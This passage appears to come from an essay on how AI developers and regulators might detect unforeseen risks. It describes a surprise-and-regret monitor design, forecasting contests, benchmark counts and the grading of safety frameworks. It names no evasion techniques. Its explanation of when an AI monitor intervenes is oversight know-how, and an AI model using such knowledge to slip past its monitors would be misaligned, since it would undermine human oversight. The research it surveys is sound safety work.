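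*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) builds something like an "other" category into the system itself. A monitor flags a surprise when an event is too far from every outcome the designers listed, and the designers extend the list after repeated flags. To avoid constant interruptions, the monitor intervenes only when the possible regret is also high. Forecasting contests supply the dated predictions, but these usually concern abilities. For example, the contest Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, described in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, covered progress on two benchmarks.

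Developers' usual safety checks mostly look for risks that people have already anticipated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found only two benchmarks that searched for entirely unforeseen behaviour, compared with 33 for behaviour that people anticipated but did not yet understand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published safety plans partly on whether they identify unknown risks, and at least one plan scored zero on this criterion because it mentioned no procedure for doing so.

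Counting incidents may become easier, since several governments have begun to introduce reporting rules. A regulator running the test would also have to collect the forecasts before each release, because nobody can reconstruct them fairly once the incidents are known.
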